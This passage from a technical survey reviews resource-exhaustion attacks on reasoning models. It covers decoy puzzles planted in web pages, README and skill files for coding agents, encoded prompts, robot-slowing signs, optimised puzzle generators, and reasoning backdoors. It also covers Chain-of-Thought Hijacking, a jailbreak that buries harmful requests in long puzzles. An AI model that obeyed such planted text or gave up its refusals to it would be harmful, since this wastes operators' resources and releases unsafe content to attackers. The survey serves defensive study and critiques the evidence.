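Coding agents read a lot of text that strangers wrote. The 2026 revision tested OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, and the open-source OpenCode with Kimi K2.6. The researchers planted decoys in README files, source code, and skill files (instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task). The agents then built small games and web applications, and all of the finished programs passed their tests.

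Decoys in skill files had the largest effect on all three agents. The table gives average tokens without and with the attack.

| Agent | Reasoning tokens | Factor | Output tokens | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 186 / 795 | 4.3 | 2,657 / 9,929 | 3.7 |
| Claude Code | 225 / 622 | 2.8 | 2,495 / 10,545 | 4.2 |
| OpenCode | 722 / 9,175 | 12.7 | 182 / 389 | 2.1 |

The researchers conclude that Claude Code is the most robust because its reasoning grew the least. A decoy in source code raised its reasoning only from 225 tokens to 253, but raised its output from 2,495 tokens to 5,314. Agents can write a program to solve the puzzle instead of working through it in their reasoning, and the operator also pays for the tokens in that program, so measurements of a slowdown attack on an agent need to count everything the agent writes. Under attack, Claude Code wrote fewer tokens than Codex when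 the decoy was in a README file or source code, but slightly more when it was in a skill file.

### Filtering and paraphrasing

Llama Guard, Lakera and GA Guard, which screen text for harmful requests or prompt injections, didn't detect the general decoy. This isn't very surprising, since a math puzzle contains nothing harmful.

The researchers then tested two defenses on MuSR, both of which change the retrieved text before the reasoning model sees it. In the first, GPT-4o filters the page to keep only what is relevant to the user's question. In the second, a model paraphrases the page, which might break up the puzzle while preserving the facts.

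| Defense | Planted text | Reasoning tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 540 | 60% |
| None | General decoy | 3,710 | 100% |
| Filtering | General decoy | 3,030 | 0% |
| Filtering | Tailored decoy | 450 | 30% |
| Paraphrasing | General decoy | 250 | 50% |
| Paraphrasing | Tailored decoy | 820 | 40% |

Filtering failed completely against the general decoy. The final answers had nothing to do with the user's question, so the filter had apparently kept the puzzle and removed the story. Against the tailored decoy, filtering removed the extra reasoning, but accuracy was half its level without an attack. A tailored decoy ties the puzzle to facts the model needs, so a filter that removes the puzzle tends to remove those facts too. An attack that fails to raise the operator's costs may therefore still cause the operator to serve wrong answers.

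Paraphrasing did better, reducing reasoning below its normal level for the general decoy and limiting it to about 1.5 times that level for the tailored one, with accuracy 10 to 20 points lower.

These accuracy figures are very rough. They are all multiples of ten, so the test may have used as few as ten questions, and a decoy surely doesn't raise accuracy from 60% to 100%. The table also lacks results for a tailored decoy without a defense, and for either defense on a clean page. The clean-page results would matter most to an operator, because nearly all retrieved pages are clean and the defense would run on every page.

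Paraphrasing also costs money. A FreshQA question comes with about 7,000 tokens of text, and a model that rewrites all of it generates roughly that many output tokens. The decoy added about 6,600 tokens to o1's reasoning, so paraphrasing every page would use about as many tokens as attacks on every page would add. It saves money only if a much cheaper model does the rewriting.

Kumar and colleagues also propose changes to the system around the model, which they didn't test. One is to use the question alone to estimate how much reasoning it needs, before the model reads any retrieved text. The attacker controls the page but not the question, so a puzzle on the page couldn't raise the estimate. This would work well for a question like "Who wrote this article?" but less well for "Is anything wrong with this contract?", where the amount of reasoning needed depends on the document. They also suggest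 monitoring the reasoning for signs of a decoy while the model is running.

### Work hidden in the question itself

A decoy is separate from the user's question, so a capable model may recognize it as irrelevant and ignore it. In *ExtendAttack*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) make this criticism of OverThink and instead put the extra work into the text the model has to read. (They are a different team from the Zhu and colleagues who built the unthinking backdoor.)

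Computers store each character as a number, and the attack replaces some characters in a question with their numbers written in unusual bases. The letter A, for example, is number 65, which is 1000001 in base 2 and 230 in base 5. The attack picks a new base at random for each character and includes a note explaining how to decode them. Each conversion is easy, but the model has to do many of them before it can start on the question.

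The researchers compared their attack with a fixed OverThink decoy on mathematics and programming problems. The table gives response length in tokens and accuracy on 150 problems from BigCodeBench, a set of realistic programming tasks.

| Model | No attack | Fixed decoy | Encoded characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 1,496 / 71.3% | 9,467 / 59.3% | 4,138 / 69.3% |
| o3 | 1,590 / 62.7% | 1,971 / 62.7% | 3,355 / 66.0% |
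| QwQ-32B | 4,535 / 63.3% | 12,818 / 15.3% | 8,891 / 64.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 5,290 / 64.7% | 10,338 / 22.0% | 7,739 / 63.3% |

The decoy failed because OpenAI's o3 mostly ignored it and the two open-weight models lost most of their accuracy, which a user would notice quickly. Encoded characters roughly doubled o3's response length without hurting its accuracy. On HumanEval, an easier set of programming problems, o3's responses grew from 769 tokens to 2,153, a slowdown factor of 2.8, and it still solved 97.6% of the problems. Its average response time rose from 17 seconds to 36.

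The criticism is fair for o3 on these tasks, but not for decoys in general. On HumanEval, the decoy made o3-mini's responses 11 times as long, while accuracy fell only from 97.0% to 95.7%. Encoded characters made the responses 3.6 times as long. The newer GPT-5 also worked through the general decoy in Kumar and colleagues' tests.

The difference may come from the task. An application that answers factual questions tells the model to rely on the retrieved page, so the model has some reason to work through a puzzle on that page. A model completing a short function doesn't need a page about Markov decision processes. Some of the lost accuracy may come from stray words, which can break a program but do no harm in a paragraph about Mars.

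The alternative made responses only 1.1 to 1.6 times as long on competition mathematics, where models already write thousands of tokens. It also depends on the explanatory note. When Zhu and colleagues removed the note, QwQ-32B's responses on BigCodeBench fell from 8,891 tokens to 5,122, apparently because the model filled in the missing letters from context instead of decoding them. Encoding more than half of the eligible characters didn't lengthen responses further.

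The experiments put the encoded characters in the user's own prompt, so an attacker using a paid service would pay for the wasted tokens. The attack makes more sense against free services, where it ties up the provider's machines. The researchers suggest that an attacker could also encode parts of a web page, but strings of numbers in the middle of words would be obvious to anyone who looked at the page.

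A provider could detect one encoding with simple pattern matching and decode it before passing the text to the model. Decoding loses no information, unlike filtering out a tailored decoy. But the attacker can change the format just as easily, and the researchers expect future models to work out the encoding without a note explaining it.

### Signs that slow down robots

For a chatbot, a slowdown mostly costs money, but a delay can endanger a robot that is waiting for a model to decide what to do next, even if the decision is right. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (Han, Wu and Chen, 2026) studied attackers who place a readable sign where a robot's camera will see it. The robot uses a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and reads signs as part of understanding a scene. The attacker needs no access to the robot's software.

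Kumar and colleagues had already shown that images can cause models to do some unnecessary reasoning. They added irrelevant visual details to pictures, such as extra labels or an abstract art style, and asked simple questions about the object shown. On 15 altered images, reasoning tokens rose by a factor of 1.5 for Claude Sonnet 5, 2.2 for GPT-5 and 2.7 for Kimi K2.6. A robot is harder to attack in one respect, because the sign has to be short and large enough to read from a distance.

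Most text on a sign has no effect. A long paragraph about community center classes left response times almost unchanged. The signs that worked combined several demands, such as a calculation, an ethical dilemma, a request for an algorithm and a rule about the format of the answer. Han and colleagues found them by generating 1,500 candidates and recombining parts of the best ones over 15 rounds. Testing every candidate in full would have taken too long because the good ones cause long responses, so they scored each candidate by checking the first 32 tokens of the response for words that had preceded long responses in earlier tests. This score predicted the ranking of full response times fairly well (rank correlation 0.73).

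OverThink gives the model a puzzle with an answer, whereas the text on these signs conflicts with the scene. In one example, the model's reasoning repeatedly stated that the child mentioned on the sign wasn't in the picture, then returned to what the vehicle should do. The model took 47.7 seconds to reach a decision, compared with 8.2 seconds when the sign had unrelated text.

The researchers digitally added their four best signs to 3,000 road photographs and asked three open-weight models for a one-sentence driving decision.

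| Model | Slowdown factor, weakest to strongest sign | Added delay exceeded in 5% of cases | Slowdown factor, printed sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-VL | 1.15–2.24 | 29.5 s | 4.74 |
| Qwen3-VL | 1.81–3.11 | 69.5 s | 2.06 |
| Gemma3 | 2.25–6.96 | 36.7 s | 2.03 |

Gemma3 has the highest factor partly because the researchers used it to develop the signs, so the other two rows are better evidence of how an attack would affect an unfamiliar robot. The rare long delays matter more for safety than the averages. A car traveling at 50 km/h covers about 410 meters in 29.5 seconds.

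However, a model that normally takes several seconds to answer is already too slow to decide when to brake. A sensible designer would leave braking to a faster system and use the language model for less urgent decisions, such as planning a route around an obstacle. The attack would then leave the robot standing still or following an outdated plan, which is less serious than failing to brake but could still block a road or a hospital corridor.

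OverThink's text decoys didn't transfer well to signs. Han and colleagues put four of them into the same part of the image, using 100 photographs. The decoys slowed Kimi-VL and Qwen3-VL by at most 12%, and Gemma3 by a factor of 2.4 to 3.8. The strongest comparison sign slowed the three models by factors of 4.5, 3.5 and 16.8, respectively. Those figures probably overstate its usual effect, since no sign's average slowdown exceeded a factor of 6.96 on any model across the full 3,000 photographs. Still, the decoys' failure on two of the models suggests that a puzzle that works in a web page won't necessarily work when printed on a sign.

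The printed-sign test used a real camera on a small robotic vehicle in an office, with the sign on a sheet of A3 paper about 1.9 meters away. The vehicle didn't move, and the researchers repeated each measurement only three times. The results show that a camera can read such a sign well enough for the attack to work, but not what would happen at driving speed, in rain, or among other signs.

A robot can't defend itself by ignoring all text, because it may need to read a stop sign. Han and colleagues recommend a strict limit on time and tokens, with a simple fallback when the model reaches it, such as a smaller model that only outputs an action. They didn't test this, but it suits a robot better than a research assistant, because a one-sentence driving decision should never need thousands of tokens and the limit can therefore be low. The fallback matters as much as the limit, since a model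 that runs out of tokens while reasoning about a sign hasn't yet output an action.

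## Prompts optimized for very long reasoning

A user can also run up a provider's costs directly with a short prompt that makes the model reason for a very long time. On services that charge by the token, this user pays for the reasoning, unlike the OverThink attacker. But many services are free or charge a flat monthly fee, and they limit the number of messages rather than tokens. On such a service, an attacker can send a 60-token puzzle and the provider has to pay for 17,000 tokens of reasoning.

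In *ReasoningBomb*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write puzzles of this kind and tested the puzzles on ten other models. They also proposed a cost model and three properties they argue any practical attack of this type must have.

### What a practical attack needs

Liu and colleagues approximate the provider's cost for one request as

C ≈ κ(L_in + L_rp + L_out),

where L_in is the number of tokens in the prompt, L_rp the number of reasoning tokens, L_out the number of tokens in the answer, and κ the average cost per token. If κ is $2 per million tokens, a 60-token prompt that produces 17,000 tokens costs the provider about 3.4 cents, almost none of it for reading the prompt. The real cost grows faster than this formula suggests. The model compares each new token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the output roughly quadruples that part of the work.

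The first property is amplification, or the output-to-input ratio, (L_rp + L_out) / L_in. Providers limit output length, so an attack that always reaches the limit has a ratio of the limit divided by L_in. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, the ratio is 533 for a 60-token prompt and 53 for a 600-token prompt. Liu and colleagues conclude that the best attack is the shortest prompt that reliably triggers near-maximal output.

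This conclusion is correct for the ratio but not for the provider's cost. By their formula, a longer prompt that reaches the same limit costs the provider slightly more. Their attacker has a message quota and pays nothing for input tokens, so he should choose the prompt that produces the most tokens per message.

The second property is stealth. Liu and colleagues measure it by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between attack traffic and normal traffic, which is zero when the two have identical distributions. As the divergence grows, the best possible detector makes fewer errors. It has one part for prompts and one for responses, so either a gibberish prompt or an endlessly repetitive response can expose the attack.

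The third property is that the attacker can search for good prompts efficiently. An obvious method, sending each puzzle to the target and rewarding the puzzle writer for long responses, slows down as it succeeds, just as the search for sponge images does. If a response takes 20 seconds at the start of training and 200 seconds at the end, the attacker can run 180 tests in the first hour and only 18 in the last.

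### Training on predicted length

Liu and colleagues avoided this slowdown by predicting the length of the reasoning. They passed each puzzle once through a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, without generating a response, and recorded the model's internal values at the puzzle's last token. A small neural network then used these values to estimate how long the model would have reasoned.

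The predictor is only moderately accurate. On puzzles held out from its training, its predictions had a correlation of 0.56 with the actual response lengths, and it identified which of two puzzles would produce the longer response about 71% of the time. It did equally well on Qwen3-32B, a model it had not been trained on. This accuracy is enough for training because the method only needs to rank puzzles against each other. But these tests left out responses that reached a limit of 16,384 tokens, so they don't show how well the predictor ranks the strongest attacks.

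Generating full responses to seven increasingly effective puzzles took 23 to 191 seconds each, while each prediction took about 0.2 milliseconds. Liu and colleagues calculate a speedup of about 439,000 times. The 0.2 milliseconds probably covers only the small network, since eight of the GPUs they used would need around 4 milliseconds just to read the large model's weights once. Even a complete prediction that took 50 milliseconds would be hundreds or thousands of times faster than a full response. The speedup also excludes the time spent generating full responses to train the predictor.

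The puzzle writer began as Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model. The researchers first fine-tuned it on 100 puzzles that fit a length limit of 128, 256 or 512 tokens, producing a separate version for each limit. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote eight puzzles at a time. Puzzles with longer predicted responses earned a higher reward, and puzzles over the length limit earned none. A penalty for moving too far from the original model kept the language natural.

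Without an extra reward for variety, the model learned to write nearly the same puzzle every time. The average similarity between puzzles was 0.99, where 1 means identical, and the extra reward lowered it to 0.54. Variety helps the attacker because a provider could store its answers to known attack prompts, a defense that Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) suggest on the project page for *ReasoningBomb*.

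### What the puzzles cost

The table gives average output length in tokens, including reasoning, for six of the ten models and for all ten together. SimpleQA contains short factual questions, and AIME 2024 is a mathematics competition. The last column is for puzzles of up to 256 tokens.

| Model | SimpleQA | AIME 2024 | ReasoningBomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 | 401 | 9,591 | 24,701 |
| GPT-5 | 1,232 | 2,222 | 6,783 |
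| Gemini 3 | 781 | 11,534 | 21,646 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 791 | 18,136 | 21,538 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 947 | 17,760 | 30,924 |
| Kimi-K2 (not a reasoning model) | 48 | 3,325 | 2,688 |
| Average of all ten | 1,158 | 11,926 | 18,759 |

Liu and colleagues report that their puzzles produce 6 to 7 times as many tokens as benign queries. This matches a comparison with the average of SimpleQA and SimpleBench, a set of everyday reasoning questions that took 4,267 tokens each. The factor is 16 compared with SimpleQA alone and 1.6 compared with the competition problems.

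They also report an output-to-input ratio of 287, which is the length of the output divided by the length of the attacker's own prompt. The factor of 6 to 7 instead compares the output with the output from other people's questions. Neither is a slowdown factor, because there is no original request to compare with. A short prompt can give a high ratio even if the response isn't unusually long; ordinary AIME problems, for example, have a ratio of 97.

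The two headline results also come from different versions of the attack. The ratio of 287 comes from the 128-token version, whose prompts averaged 60 tokens and produced 17,096 tokens of output. The 256-token version produced the average output of 18,759 tokens, but its ratio was only 104. An attacker limited to a set number of messages would still prefer the 256-token version because it produces more output per message.

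Training the puzzle writer accounts for only part of these token counts. Before any training, the same small model produced puzzles that took 12,201 tokens, and puzzles from another untrained model took 13,904. The full training procedure beat the higher of these figures by 35%. Other attacks did better on some models. An OverThink-style decoy made GPT-5 write 11,301 tokens, although it needed a much longer prompt.

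### Detection and the effect on a server

Liu and colleagues tried a set of detectors that together flagged 1.6% of the puzzles, compared with 1.1% of the AIME problems. One filter looked for unnatural text, while GPT-4o judged whether each prompt seemed designed to cause excessive reasoning and also read the first 2,000 tokens of each response. The same detectors flagged every prompt from two older attacks, one of which used gibberish and the other very long instructions. The researchers tested only the 512-token version, with Qwen3-32B as the target.

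In a simulation of a server that handles one request at a time, replacing 10% of SimpleQA questions with attack puzzles cut the number of ordinary requests served from 8.5 to 4.3 per minute. The puzzles took up 64% of the computing time, which is about what we would expect if each puzzle takes 16 times as long as a SimpleQA question. In every 100 requests, the 10 puzzles would then take as long as 160 questions, compared with the other 90 requests, and 160 / (160 + 90) is 64%.

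The attackers' share depends heavily on what the other customers ask. If they were asking SimpleBench questions, a puzzle would take only about 4.4 times as long as an ordinary request, and the attackers' share would be about 33%. The simulation allowed up to 32,000 tokens per response. With a limit of 4,000, the share fell to 27%, but that limit would also cut off many legitimate answers.

### Searching with short trial responses

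An attacker can also search for prompts by querying the target itself. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkTrap*, tested such a method on eight models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The attacker sees only the text of the responses. Because tokens, unlike pixels, can't be changed slightly, Li and colleagues search over lists of numbers instead:

1. Generate a batch of candidates, each a list of 20 numbers.
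2. Use a fixed random formula to expand each list into 20 vectors, one for each token of the prompt.
3. Replace each vector with the closest real token in the vocabulary of an open-weight model.
4. Send the resulting prompts to the target and count the tokens in each response.
5. Generate the next batch near the candidates that produced the longest responses, and repeat.

Searching over only 20 numbers makes the attacker's problem manageable. Each token's vector can have about 4,000 numbers, so a 20-token prompt might otherwise require adjusting about 80,000. The prompts this search produces are often hard to read, which could make them easier for a filter to catch.

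The search uses 10,000 to 100,000 tokens and costs roughly $0.10 to $0.50, according to the slides for Li, Wang and colleagues' (2026) conference talk on *ThinkTrap*. The slowdown that Liu and colleagues describe has little effect on the search, because Li and colleagues capped every response at 4,096 tokens. A budget of 100,000 tokens covers only about 24 responses of that length, so a successful search has to be short.

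ThinkTrap produced longer responses than four earlier methods on seven of the eight models, the exception being Llama 3.2 with a very small search budget. But the 4,096-token cap makes it impossible to compare these lengths with ReasoningBomb's 18,759 tokens, because a response that reached the cap might otherwise have stopped at 5,000 tokens or continued to 50,000. Even without an attack, DeepSeek-R1 needs far more than 4,096 tokens for a typical AIME problem.

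Li and colleagues also attacked a language-model service on their own server with 16 Ascend processors. Sending five to ten attack prompts per minute reduced throughput to as little as 1% of normal and made users wait up to 100 times as long for the first token. Memory use doubled in one test, and some processes eventually crashed. The effect was much larger than in Liu and colleagues' simulation, which is somewhat surprising because five 4,096-token responses per minute would require only about 340 tokens per second. If the same cap applied, the server must have had little spare capacity. A large provider could spread the same requests over many machines.

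### Problems that don't make sense

Reasoning models often keep reasoning when a problem has no answer, because nothing they try works. In *Inducing Overthink*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) exploited this with a genetic algorithm, which combines and alters the most successful candidate prompts over several generations.

The attack first splits ordinary math problems into premises and a final question. The algorithm then swaps questions between problems, exchanges single premises, or adds or deletes premises. For example, a question about how much Maria spent on books might follow a description of the seats on a train. The algorithm keeps the problems that lead to long reasoning with many words of hesitation or self-correction. It ran for five generations with ten problems at a time, or about 60 queries per target.

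The table shows average response lengths in tokens, before and after the attack. SVAMP contains simple word problems, and MATH contains competition problems.

| Model | SVAMP | Factor | MATH | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 202 / 3,589 | 17.8 | 355 / 8,817 | 24.8 |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 634 / 5,447 | 8.6 | 3,618 / 13,007 | 3.6 |
| OpenAI o3 | 239 / 3,346 | 14.0 | 416 / 1,618 | 3.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 455 / 594 | 1.3 | 2,889 / 12,147 | 4.2 |

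The 26.1-fold increase that Wang and colleagues emphasize compares DeepSeek-R1's longest response on MATH before the attack with its longest one after it. Most of the average increases are much smaller. They are also uncertain, because in a separate test DeepSeek-R1's responses on SVAMP without the attack averaged 685 tokens instead of 202. With that baseline, the average increase on SVAMP would fall from 17.8-fold to 5.2-fold.

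Removing a necessary premise by hand produces part of the effect without a genetic algorithm. When other researchers did this, DeepSeek-R1 wrote an average of 4,323 tokens on the MATH problems. The algorithm roughly doubled that length. The attack also transferred between models. Problems evolved on Qwen3-14B, a small open-weight model, made the four larger models write 2.3 to 8.1 times as much on SVAMP.

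A model could defend against this attack by detecting that the question is unrelated to the premises and stating this in its output. This defense does not work when the problem is valid but takes a long time to solve.

### Choosing hard puzzles with a solver

An attacker doesn't need to query a language model to find valid puzzles that take a long time to solve. *SMTrap* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used Z3, a conventional program that finds solutions satisfying a set of rules. Z3 makes assumptions, works out their consequences and backs up when it reaches a contradiction, called a conflict. Reasoning models work through Sudoku in a similar way, so Yang and colleagues expected puzzles that led Z3 to more conflicts to produce longer reasoning.

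Their method starts with a completed Sudoku and hides about 70% of the numbers. It then repeatedly swaps one visible clue for another, checks that the puzzle still has exactly one solution, and keeps the version with the most conflicts. They did the same with zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out who lives in which house from a list of clues. On a single ordinary processor, making a Sudoku took 36 seconds and making a zebra puzzle took 46 seconds.

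The researchers tested these puzzles and ReasoningBomb prompts on seven models. The table gives average output in tokens.

| Model | ReasoningBomb | SMTrap Sudoku | SMTrap zebra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 5,739 | 59,191 | 124,522 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2,491 | 28,942 | 31,029 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14,388 | 32,392 | 28,663 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 69,644 | 109,300 | 91,677 |
| GLM-5.1 | 31,354 | 115,334 | 80,271 |
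| MiniMax-M2.7 | 34,944 | 77,041 | 85,593 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 26,315 | 75,354 | 92,776 |
| Average | 26,411 | 71,079 | 76,362 |

ReasoningBomb had little effect on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, although it had made their predecessors write far more. GPT-4o flagged 6 of the 30 ReasoningBomb prompts (20%), compared with none of the 30 Sudoku puzzles and 10 of the 30 zebra puzzles. Liu and colleagues had also used GPT-4o as a judge but found a detection rate below 2% for ReasoningBomb, so detection rates seem to depend a lot on the judge's instructions and the sample of prompts.

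Most of SMTrap's advantage probably comes from using Sudoku and zebra puzzles, not from the solver. On GPT-5.5, Sudoku puzzles with few conflicts already took 20,941 tokens, and those with many conflicts took 27,176, or 30% more. The increase was also 30% for zebra puzzles. This fits the OverThink result that Sudoku took more tokens than Olympiad problems.

The evidence that conflicts predict reasoning length is mixed. Yang and colleagues found correlations of 0.90 for Sudoku and 0.79 for zebra puzzles. But they first grouped the puzzles into 12 difficulty levels, which hides much of the variation between individual puzzles. The number of clues also varied.

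Verma (2026), in *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard*, ran a stricter test on a different task, deciding whether a logical formula could be true. The test compared formulas of similar size and density that caused very different numbers of conflicts in a solver. Only one reasoning model gave enough usable answers. It wrote a median of 8,385 tokens on the formulas that were hard for the solver and 9,998 on the easier ones. With a higher token limit, the difference reversed but was no longer statistically significant. The model wrote the most on random formulas that were the easiest for the solver, reaching the limit of 16,384 tokens on all 28 it attempted.

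These results are compatible, since Sudoku and logical formulas are different tasks and Verma's result comes from one model. Conflicts may help an attacker choose among Sudoku puzzles but not help much in finding other problems that make a model reason for a long time.

Access to tools can also defeat the attack. On OpenAI's website, GPT-5.5 could write a program to solve the puzzle instead of reasoning. When Yang and colleagues told it not to use code, the average time for the harder Sudoku puzzles rose from 144 to 315 seconds. For GPT-5.4, zebra puzzles with this instruction took almost 22 minutes. A provider can ignore the instruction and send recognizable puzzles to an ordinary solver, which reduced token use by about 90% in their test. The attacker would then have to find a type of puzzle that the provider doesn't recognize.

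### Attacks that use the model's weights

An attacker with white-box access can lengthen reasoning more directly. In 2025, Si and colleagues published an attack that adds an optimized suffix to a question. The attacker calculates how replacing each token in the suffix would affect the model's next steps, then chooses replacements that make the model more likely to start another line of reasoning and less likely to finish. Liu and colleagues describe the attack as having a three-part objective that aims to prolong the reasoning and delay its end.

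This approach has two serious limits. An attacker targeting a commercial model has to optimize the suffix on an open-weight substitute and hope it transfers. Optimized suffixes are also usually gibberish, which filters for unnatural text can catch.

Liu and colleagues didn't test Si's attack, but they tested Engorgio, an older attack that uses gradients to keep a model from ending its output. Responses to its prompts averaged between 282 and 731 tokens across the ten models, shorter than responses to ordinary factual questions. The test put Engorgio at a disadvantage, because the attack assumes access to the target's weights and these prompts were generated without it. Anyone attacking a commercial service would also lack that access.

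Backdoors require the attacker to have even more control. BadThink and BadReasoner, both from 2025, tamper with fine-tuning data so that the model reasons at length when the prompt contains a trigger and normally otherwise. They are the opposite of the backdoor that makes a model skip its reasoning. BadThink is designed to leave the final answer unchanged. BadReasoner lets the attacker adjust the amount of extra reasoning by repeating the trigger.

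Deadlock, also from 2025, pushes the model to write a word such as "Wait" or "But" at the end of each reasoning step. Wang and colleagues say this can produce an almost endless loop. The attacker optimizes an internal vector to have this effect. Ordinary text can't reproduce the vector reliably, so the attacker has to build it into the model and link it to a trigger.

As with the backdoor that skips reasoning, the attacker has to get the victim to run a tampered model. This is much less realistic against OpenAI or Anthropic, which train and host their own models. Once the backdoor is in place, triggering it takes only a few tokens and no search.

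### Who would pay for an attack

An attacker on a metered service pays for most of the damage. At Claude Fable 5.2's output price, a response of 18,759 tokens would cost the attacker 75 cents. The provider presumably makes a profit on that request, so it would lose money only if the extra load slowed down other customers. An attacker who used a stolen account would shift the bill to its owner.

Flat-rate plans are more vulnerable, but the attacker's financial leverage is much smaller than the output-to-input ratio suggests. Suppose a plan costs $20 a month and allows 100 messages a day, and a million tokens cost the provider $2. The table shows what one account would cost the provider if the account's owner used every message.

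| Type of message | Tokens per message | Provider's monthly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 2,700 | $16 |
| AIME problems | 11,926 | $72 |
| ReasoningBomb | 18,759 | $113 |
| SMTrap zebra puzzles | 76,362 | $458 |

With ReasoningBomb, the attacker pays $20 to cause a loss of $93. Causing a loss of $1 million a month would take about 10,800 accounts and $215,000 in fees. With SMTrap, it would take about 2,300 accounts and $46,000. A determined competitor might pay $46,000, but thousands of accounts that send only puzzles would be hard to hide. An attacker could also do much of the damage without any optimization, by pasting in old competition problems.

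Attackers pay no fees on free services, and Li and colleagues point out that several of the open-weight models they tested were available through free plans. Small companies that run their own models may be the most exposed, since they have fewer machines to handle a sudden load.

Providers can also limit their losses by counting tokens instead of messages toward a user's quota, so that long responses use up the attacker's allowance. Like a cap on output, this doesn't depend on recognizing the attack.

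OWASP, which publishes lists of common software security risks, includes "unbounded consumption" in its 2025 top ten. The listing shows that security specialists take the risk seriously, but it isn't evidence that attackers are exploiting it. The measurements above all come from researchers' own tests and simulations, and they don't establish whether anyone has used these prompts against a commercial service. A provider might have trouble detecting such an attack, because a customer who submits fifty difficult Sudoku puzzles a day may be a legitimate user.

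## Chain-of-Thought Hijacking and the weakening of refusals

The puzzles in the last two sections waste computation, but the model's answers usually stay harmless. Chain-of-Thought Hijacking is a jailbreak that uses similar puzzles to get an unsafe answer. The attacker has the model work through a long, harmless puzzle along with a request it would normally refuse. Jianli Zhao and four co-authors presented the attack in *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* in October 2025. They claim that long reasoning weakens refusals. In contrast, OpenAI had concluded from o1 that more reasoning generally makes a model safer, even though attacks succeeded more often on o1's longest chains of thought.

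The attack worked very well on several leading models of 2025. The evidence that it works because the reasoning is long is much weaker.

### Success rates on four commercial models

The attack prompt contains a puzzle, such as a Sudoku or a logic grid, followed by the harmful request and a short instruction to give the final answer. Another language model writes candidate prompts. An automated program sends each one to the target model, records whether the target refused and how long it reasoned, and uses this feedback to improve the next candidate. The attack needs only black-box access.

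Zhao and colleagues used the first 100 requests in HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro judge the answers. The table compares their attack success rates with those of three earlier jailbreaks for reasoning models.

| Attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro | OpenAI o4-mini | Grok 3 mini | Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mousetrap | 44% | 25% | 60% | 22% |
| H-CoT | 60% | 65% | 66% | 11% |
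| AutoRAN | 69% | 47% | 61% | 5% |
| Chain-of-Thought Hijacking | 99% | 94% | 100% | 94% |

These rates come from a search that could try several prompts, so they don't measure how often a single prompt works. An attack that gets more tries than the others will also look stronger in this comparison.

Before publishing, the researchers sent their prompts, code and logs to several developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. All acknowledged receipt, and several were evaluating mitigations. None appears to have published a specific response since, and there seems to be no controlled test of the attack on models released in 2026. In the blog post *The model flagged its own manipulation in its thinking trace*, a user describes getting hacking instructions from a consumer preview of Gemini 3 Pro in late 2025 after giving it puzzles for a few turns. The enterprise version didn't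 have the problem. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that success rates can differ between versions of the same model, and the difference could be larger between models such as Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude Fable 5.2.

### Tests that varied the reasoning

The researchers first ran a small test on s1-32B, an open-weight reasoning model, giving it the same harmful instructions with three amounts of reasoning. Attacks succeeded 27% of the time when a short placeholder replaced the reasoning, 51% when the model reasoned for its natural length, and 80% when the prompt encouraged long, step-by-step reasoning. The Fortune article *AI reasoning models that can ‘think’ are more vulnerable to jailbreak attacks* (Nolan, 2025) repeated these figures without mentioning that they came from a single open-weight model.

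In this test, the model reasoned about the harmful request itself rather than a puzzle, so the success rates can't show that harmless reasoning crowds out the request. The prompt for long reasoning also urged the model to work on the problem, which may have made it more willing to help however long it reasoned.

Zhao and colleagues also tried the full attack on GPT-5-mini, with 50 requests at each of three effort settings. It succeeded on 36 requests (72%) at minimal effort, 38 (76%) at low effort and 34 (68%) at high effort. These differences could easily be chance, and high effort gave the model little protection. If longer reasoning made the attack stronger, we would expect high effort to be the most vulnerable setting. But the effort setting influences reasoning length without determining it, and the puzzle may have led to similar amounts of reasoning at all three settings.

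### The refusal dilution hypothesis

Zhao and colleagues call their explanation refusal dilution. A language model computes each new token from a mix of information about earlier tokens, weighted by attention. They hypothesize that the tokens of a harmful request push the model toward refusing, while harmless tokens push it away. As the harmless reasoning grows, the request makes up less of the mix.

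If a model paid equal attention to every token, a 50-token request would get 5% of its attention in a context of 1,000 tokens and about 0.1% in a context of 47,000. Real models can concentrate on a few important tokens, however, so a long context doesn't have to dilute the request. The researchers looked for dilution in Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model with 40 layers:

1. They gave the model harmful and harmless instructions and recorded its activations, the lists of numbers it computes at each layer. Subtracting the average activation for harmless instructions from the average for harmful ones gives a "refusal direction". The strongest one came from layer 25.
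2. They checked that this direction controls refusals. Removing it from the activations raised the model's compliance with harmful requests from 11% to 91%. Adding it reduced compliance with harmless requests from 94% to 1%.
3. They defined the refusal component as R = h · v, where h is the activation at the last token and v is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but with only two, v might be (0.6, 0.8). An activation of (5, 5) would then give R = 7, and an activation of (1, 3) would give R = 3, a weaker signal to refuse.
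4. They took about 47,000 tokens of the model's reasoning about a puzzle and cut out the middle to make five shorter versions, the shortest with 1,000 tokens. They measured R at the end of each version. When the prompt included a harmful request, R in the later layers fell as the reasoning got longer.
5. They divided the model's attention to the harmful request by its attention to the text of the puzzle. This ratio fell from 0.190 with 1,000 tokens of reasoning to 0.158 with 4,000, the most their hardware could handle in this test.
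6. They disabled 60 attention heads, which are the parts of the model that distribute attention. They chose heads in layers 15 to 35 whose attention ratio fell as the reasoning grew. Without these heads, R barely distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. Disabling random heads had much less effect.

### Gaps in the causal evidence

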